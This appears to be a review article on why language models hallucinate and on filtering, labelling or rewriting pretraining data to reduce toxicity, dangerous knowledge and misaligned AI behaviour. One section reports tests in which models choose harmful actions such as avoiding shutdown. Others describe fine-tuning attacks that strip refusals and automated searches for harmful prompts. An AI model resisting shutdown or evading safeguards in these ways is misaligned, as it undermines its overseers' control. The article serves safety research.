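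They prove that pretraining leads to some invention even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof compares writing with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only statements from V.
2. Make a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text and half are errors chosen at random.
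3. Use the language model as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as a verdict of "valid".
4. Let m be the share of verdicts that are wrong. The probability that the model writes an error is then at least

2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often the training source contains them. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because if the model wrote such statements too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the loss.

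Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text. Ignoring leap years, one date is correct and 364 are wrong. With no pattern to learn from, the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so m is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

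A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict its training text badly, because obituaries state birthdays without expressing doubt about them. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to name a date. Schulman argued that fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know has the same effect.

### Counting the facts that appear once

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often the model will have to write about a fact it has never seen. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, eight for each of 100 celebrities and one for each of 200 other people. If we remove one statement at a time, the person it describes is missing from the remaining 999 only when they are one of those 200, which happens in 20% of cases.

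This share is a good estimate of how often a new statement from the same source will be about a person the model has never encountered. The method goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the source will write about such people about 20% of the time and will almost always get the date wrong. It may well have memorised the 200 birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

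The proven minimum is below 20% because it allows for chance. With a million training statements, a fifth of them about people mentioned once, the theorem guarantees that a calibrated model (δ = 0) has an error rate of at least 7.7%. With 100 million statements, the minimum rises to 18.0%. Both minimums hold with 99% probability.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination changed with the share of such facts, as the theory predicts.

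The argument also explains what models get right. They rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, and they rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats those facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* contrasts these cases with a pet's birthday, which no pattern can predict.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof does not show that a finished assistant must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. Fine-tuning can move a model toward this behavior, as Gekhman's experiment with "I don't know" answers showed, but the model then no longer imitates its pretraining text.

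Other researchers have claimed more broadly that hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that any language model must make infinitely many errors in some possible world. It objects that the proof counts every kind of error as a hallucination, and that a model could avoid many of these errors by admitting ignorance. It also reports a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who accept that hallucinations are unavoidable in principle but argue that they can become rare enough to hardly matter.

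Some common hallucinations don't fit the birthday example. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications are listed in many places, such as journals, library catalogues and their authors' web pages, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. In another example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The question contains the information needed to answer it, but the model reads tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly by spelling out the word.

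*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proposes instead that hallucination results from storing facts in limited space. This could explain the references better, since a model may have seen a title many times without having room to store every detail. It is compatible with the first explanation, which concerns facts missing from the text rather than facts the model didn't fully retain.

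The size of the minimum also depends on the assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound becomes meaningless once the training text is large enough compared with the number of statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala avoid this only by making a further assumption about the probabilities of those statements. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a safer guide to which subjects will be prone to errors than to a real model's exact error rate.

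### Tests that reward guessing

Assistants still guess, even though later training can teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses, and no chance if it admits ignorance. Nine of the ten benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

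"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

The *Nature* paper tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. A model answered each of 4,326 short factual questions twice. If it judged its two answers inconsistent, it declined to answer. The table gives the results in per cent, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

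| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and a seventh of its right ones. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject it for all four models. When scoring deducted one point per wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score.

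When the questions included the scoring rule, the models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty, including zero. But the zero-penalty result comes from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined, so it doesn't show that caution had stopped reducing accuracy.

Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models adjusted to the stakes but still overestimated their chances of being right.

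This is convincing evidence that ordinary scoring makes a cautious model look worse. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from tests scored this way, because a developer can penalise wrong answers in RL whatever the public leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state how sure an assistant should be before it answers, so tests that don't state this are closer to normal use.

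### How often current models invent answers

Models differ widely in how often they give false answers about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 microbes with made-up names and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply for unknown species. About a third of all replies still assigned the invented species to a group. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for the larger GPT-5 and 92% for a small Llama model, so size alone doesn't determine it. Copying can't easily explain these false answers, since the names were invented.

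The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a broader test with difficult questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 at its highest setting. Easier questions don't explain the rise, because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models also score almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it either.

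Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not fully correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%.

At certain settings, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which means they give wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the next lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

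## Filtering, labelling and rewriting training text

Developers can filter, label or rewrite false, hateful or dangerous passages in the training text. Filtering removes them, but it can't help with facts the text never contained, such as a person's birthday. Labelling keeps the passages but marks them, so the model can learn from them and the developer can later tell it to avoid similar text. Rewriting replaces them with better text.

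Suppose that 70 of every 100 replies to a comment are civil and 30 are hostile, and that a classifier detects 27 of the hostile ones. If the developer trains on the text unchanged, the loss is lowest when the model gives hostile replies a probability of 30%.

- Filtering leaves 73 replies, 3 of them hostile, so the ideal probability falls to about 4%.
- Labelling puts a "bad" tag before the 27 hostile replies and a "good" tag before the other 73. The loss on a reply becomes −log p(tag) − log p(reply | tag). If the developer then starts every answer with the "good" tag, the probability of hostility is again 3 in 73.
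- Rewriting turns the 27 replies into civil ones, so 3 in 100 are hostile.

A model that imitated its data perfectly would therefore write equally civil replies after filtering and after labelling. But the labelled data still contains the hostile replies, so the model can learn to recognise hostility and learn any facts those replies contain.

### Word lists and classifiers

Filtering with a list of banned words takes the least compute. C4, a dataset built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, excludes every page containing a word from a public list of "dirty" and "naughty" words. The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

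*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without its list of banned words. The list removed 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens, because a long page is more likely to contain at least one banned word. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

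The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect figures are rough because the program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets.

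African American English accounts for 0.07% of the pages remaining in C4, and by the same figures it would have accounted for only about 0.11% without the word list, so the list isn't the main reason the dialect is rare there. Dodge and colleagues still recommend against word lists, which also miss hateful text that contains no banned word.

A trained classifier can take context into account. People or a large model first label thousands of examples, and a smaller model learns to predict the labels. The smaller model scores every page, and the developer removes pages that score above a chosen threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API's toxicity scores to test several thresholds on a version of C4 made without the word-list filter. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and then fine-tuned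 it on question answering.

| Pages removed | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic pages (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on text most heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. The opposite filter, which removed the least toxic pages, gave the best recognition on every test, so it would better suit a website that wants a model to moderate comments.

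Having less text probably causes some of the damage to question answering, but it can't be the whole explanation. Removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the results, while removing the most toxic 5% made them slightly worse.

Filtering for quality can increase toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed pages that a quality classifier rated poorly, models trained on the remaining text answered questions better but wrote more toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources.

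Developers still filter training text but publish few details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual and similar material, and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. It leaves methods tailored to detecting individual kinds of harm to future work.

### Training with good and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a form of labelling called conditional training. They pretrained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the team put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of the sentence based on the score. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" tag.

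The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The team ran similar experiments on personal information and on badly formatted Python code. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted output on all three tasks. On personal information and code, however, it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. The team used distance from GPT-3 as a measure of lost general ability.

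The comparison somewhat favours labelling. The team tagged individual sentences but filtered whole documents, so filtering could remove many good sentences along with a few bad ones. The classifier that assigned the tags also graded the results, so a model could score well by writing insults the classifier misses.

Tagging worked better when it started earlier in pretraining. The score on personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags from the halfway point and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. The model trained with tags throughout was also harder to attack. Another model, searching for harmful prompts, needed ten rounds to raise its score to the level the late-tagged model reached after one. But the score of the model with tags throughout kept rising with each round, so the tags had not removed the behaviour.

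### Could some toxic text be useful?

A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity poorly, which would make it harder to reduce in later training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument geometrically in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions in its internal activity. In a small artificial experiment, a rare concept overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the concept's share of the data grew. If toxicity overlaps little with other concepts, pushing a model away from it should do less damage to the model's other abilities.

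To test this on language, they trained versions of Olmo-1B on C4 with added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, while the amount of C4 text stayed the same. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100.

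| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
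| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, although its advantage after SFT was only about two points. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares.

Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text more, to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the strongly steered clean model and the 4chan model with medium steering, which had a similar loss of 2.85. The 4chan model was then much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen, at 8.2, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3, so the benefit is less general than it appears from the last row of the table.

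Nobody has shown that the 10% figure holds for large models, and Li and colleagues tell developers to find their own percentage. Their best mixture contained about 2 billion tokens of 4chan text, while a 15-trillion-token corpus that is 2% toxic contains more than a hundred times as much toxic text. If the number of toxic examples matters rather than their share, adding more would not help. Larger models also have more dimensions, so their concepts may overlap less to begin with.

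Some indirect evidence suggests that large models tolerate bad text well. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when the supply of pretraining text is limited, not filtering it at all can produce the best language model. It also cites theoretical work in which cleaning the data helps a model too weak to represent the noise but hurts one that can represent it. This research is mainly about text quality, so it doesn't show that toxic text makes a large assistant easier to correct.

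### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers also rewrite harmless web text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common forms of rewriting, which turn a page into either clear prose like Wikipedia's or questions and answers. Either can make ordinary pages more useful for training. Rewriting a harmful page is harder, because the new version should keep the facts and explain the harm.

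Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined rewriting with filtering and labelling to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Two classifiers rated each page from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team kept the higher rating. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote harmful pages in formats such as podcasts and lessons, producing 100 billion tokens. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Its opening gives the moral context but not the place or year, so a rewrite can lose facts even when it is meant to preserve them.

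The team rewrote the worst pages as conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those conversations as educational articles. They also scattered a warning tag through the remaining harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag.

Before any instruction training, the model pretrained on altered text completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for one pretrained on ordinary text. After SFT that included refusals, both rates were close to zero. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would have seen no benefit from changing the pretraining data.

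### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training text to keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights are public, since anyone can fine-tune these so that they no longer refuse requests.

The team filtered the pretraining corpus in two stages. A language model extracted technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents, and a program flagged every page in the corpus that contained at least two of them. About 92% of pages were not flagged and needed no further check. A small classifier then sorted the flagged pages into dangerous material and ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged page.

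The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers about the removed subject one at a time, and their results on unrelated subjects did not fall. The models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection if the model can search the web. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text, but they found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

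Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training text instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for knowledge a developer might want to remove. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest models filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. The evidence on how model size changes the effect of filtering is much better than the equivalent evidence for adding toxic text.

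### Text about how AI behaves

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. An assistant that learns from such text how AIs usually behave might behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their text about AI. Two of the models were trained on text that included millions of documents written by other models, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

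Each test question described a situation and offered a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers based the new documents on some of the questions and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Questions used for the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
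| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and the improvement carried over to the held-back questions. The added bad examples had no effect on those questions, so the evidence that stories about dangerous AI make models dangerous is weaker and rests mainly on the improvement after filtering. The filter also removed 9% of the pretraining documents, including neutral ones about AI. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting safely as an agent.

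### Which changes survive fine-tuning?

The programmes tested this with very different kinds of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues first gave every model the same SFT with refusals, then fine-tuned each one on harmless school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Success of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
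| With rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With educational articles as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and the search procedure as well | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, which fits the argument that a model needs to see harmful text to learn how to respond to it. Together, the rewritten text, refusals and articles halved the rate seen with ordinary text. Warning tags had to be in the pretraining data to work well. When the team introduced them only during SFT, the success rate after mathematics training was about 30%. The result in the last row also depends on the search procedure, which someone running their own copy of the model could switch off.

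*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when such changes to the training text began and also tested the models after mathematics training. The models were safest with the search procedure if the changes began at the start of pretraining, while starting at the beginning or a fifth of the way through worked well without the procedure.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much harder test, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on the subject that the filter removed. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had generally failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, failed quickly even after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so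 a determined attacker could continue for longer, though suitable text might be harder to obtain than computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering protects against dangerous knowledge but not harmful behaviour because a fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests requires no particular knowledge. This is plausible given how cross-entropy training works. A model can't work out a missing laboratory result from other text, so an attacker has to teach it each missing fact. Ordinary text already contains most of what a model needs to write an insult or comply with a request. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and nobody has tested both kinds of filtering in otherwise identical models.

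Adding examples of good AI behaviour to the pretraining text still reduced harmful choices after SFT on about 2 million conversations and then direct preference optimisation. When the prompt asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with these examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the examples only near the end of pretraining, which takes much less compute to try. The examples did not prevent the broad misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, and the researchers did not test RL.

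Later results are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews similar experiments in which developers train a model on documents about good behaviour after pretraining and before fine-tuning. In one, the effects persisted through RL. In another, they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and the model showed no clear improvement in realistic conversations or agent tasks.

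### What it costs

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. One of the classifiers for SafeLM had 7 billion parameters, so running it on a token takes about 14 billion operations, while training the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM on that token takes about 10 billion. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same classifier would add about 2% to the training compute. A first check that takes little compute can reduce the total further. Because O'Brien and colleagues sent only the flagged pages to their classifier, it used 0.83% of the compute for training.

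*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens make a model more toxic and suppresses their effect during training, reducing toxicity by up to a factor of ten. The estimates can come from a model with 7.5 times fewer parameters than the one being trained.

Rewriting a whole corpus takes far more computation than classifying it, unless the rewriter is small. By the same rule, rewriting text with a 70-billion-parameter model takes as many operations as training a 23-billion-parameter model on it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports better results from a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter than from a method that used a 70-billion-parameter one, at as little as a thirtieth of the cost. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) likewise reports that its method for cleaning toxic text worked better with small models than with larger ones.

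Classifier errors are hard to avoid when bad text is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pages are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless pages. It removes 18 toxic pages and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of what it removes is harmless.

Classifier mistakes do more harm in languages with little text. Ziems and colleagues note that the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. Labelling keeps wrongly flagged pages in the training text, but the mistakes can still affect the model. If the classifier tags most pages in a dialect as "bad", a model that always starts from the "good" tag will learn to avoid the dialect. Larger training runs may tolerate random errors, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering could work with noisy labels given enough compute, but that tolerance may not extend to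 errors that consistently fall on one dialect.

Changing the text can also reduce a model's general ability. In the experiments on AI behaviour, the added examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 points. Rewriting can also spread one model's style across millions of pages. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found fewer distinct word pairs in rewritten text than in equal-sized samples of the original pages. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rewritten text helps less when its style varies too little. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that more varied instructions for the rewriter help only up to about 20 billion tokens, so its method always mixes rewritten text with original pages.
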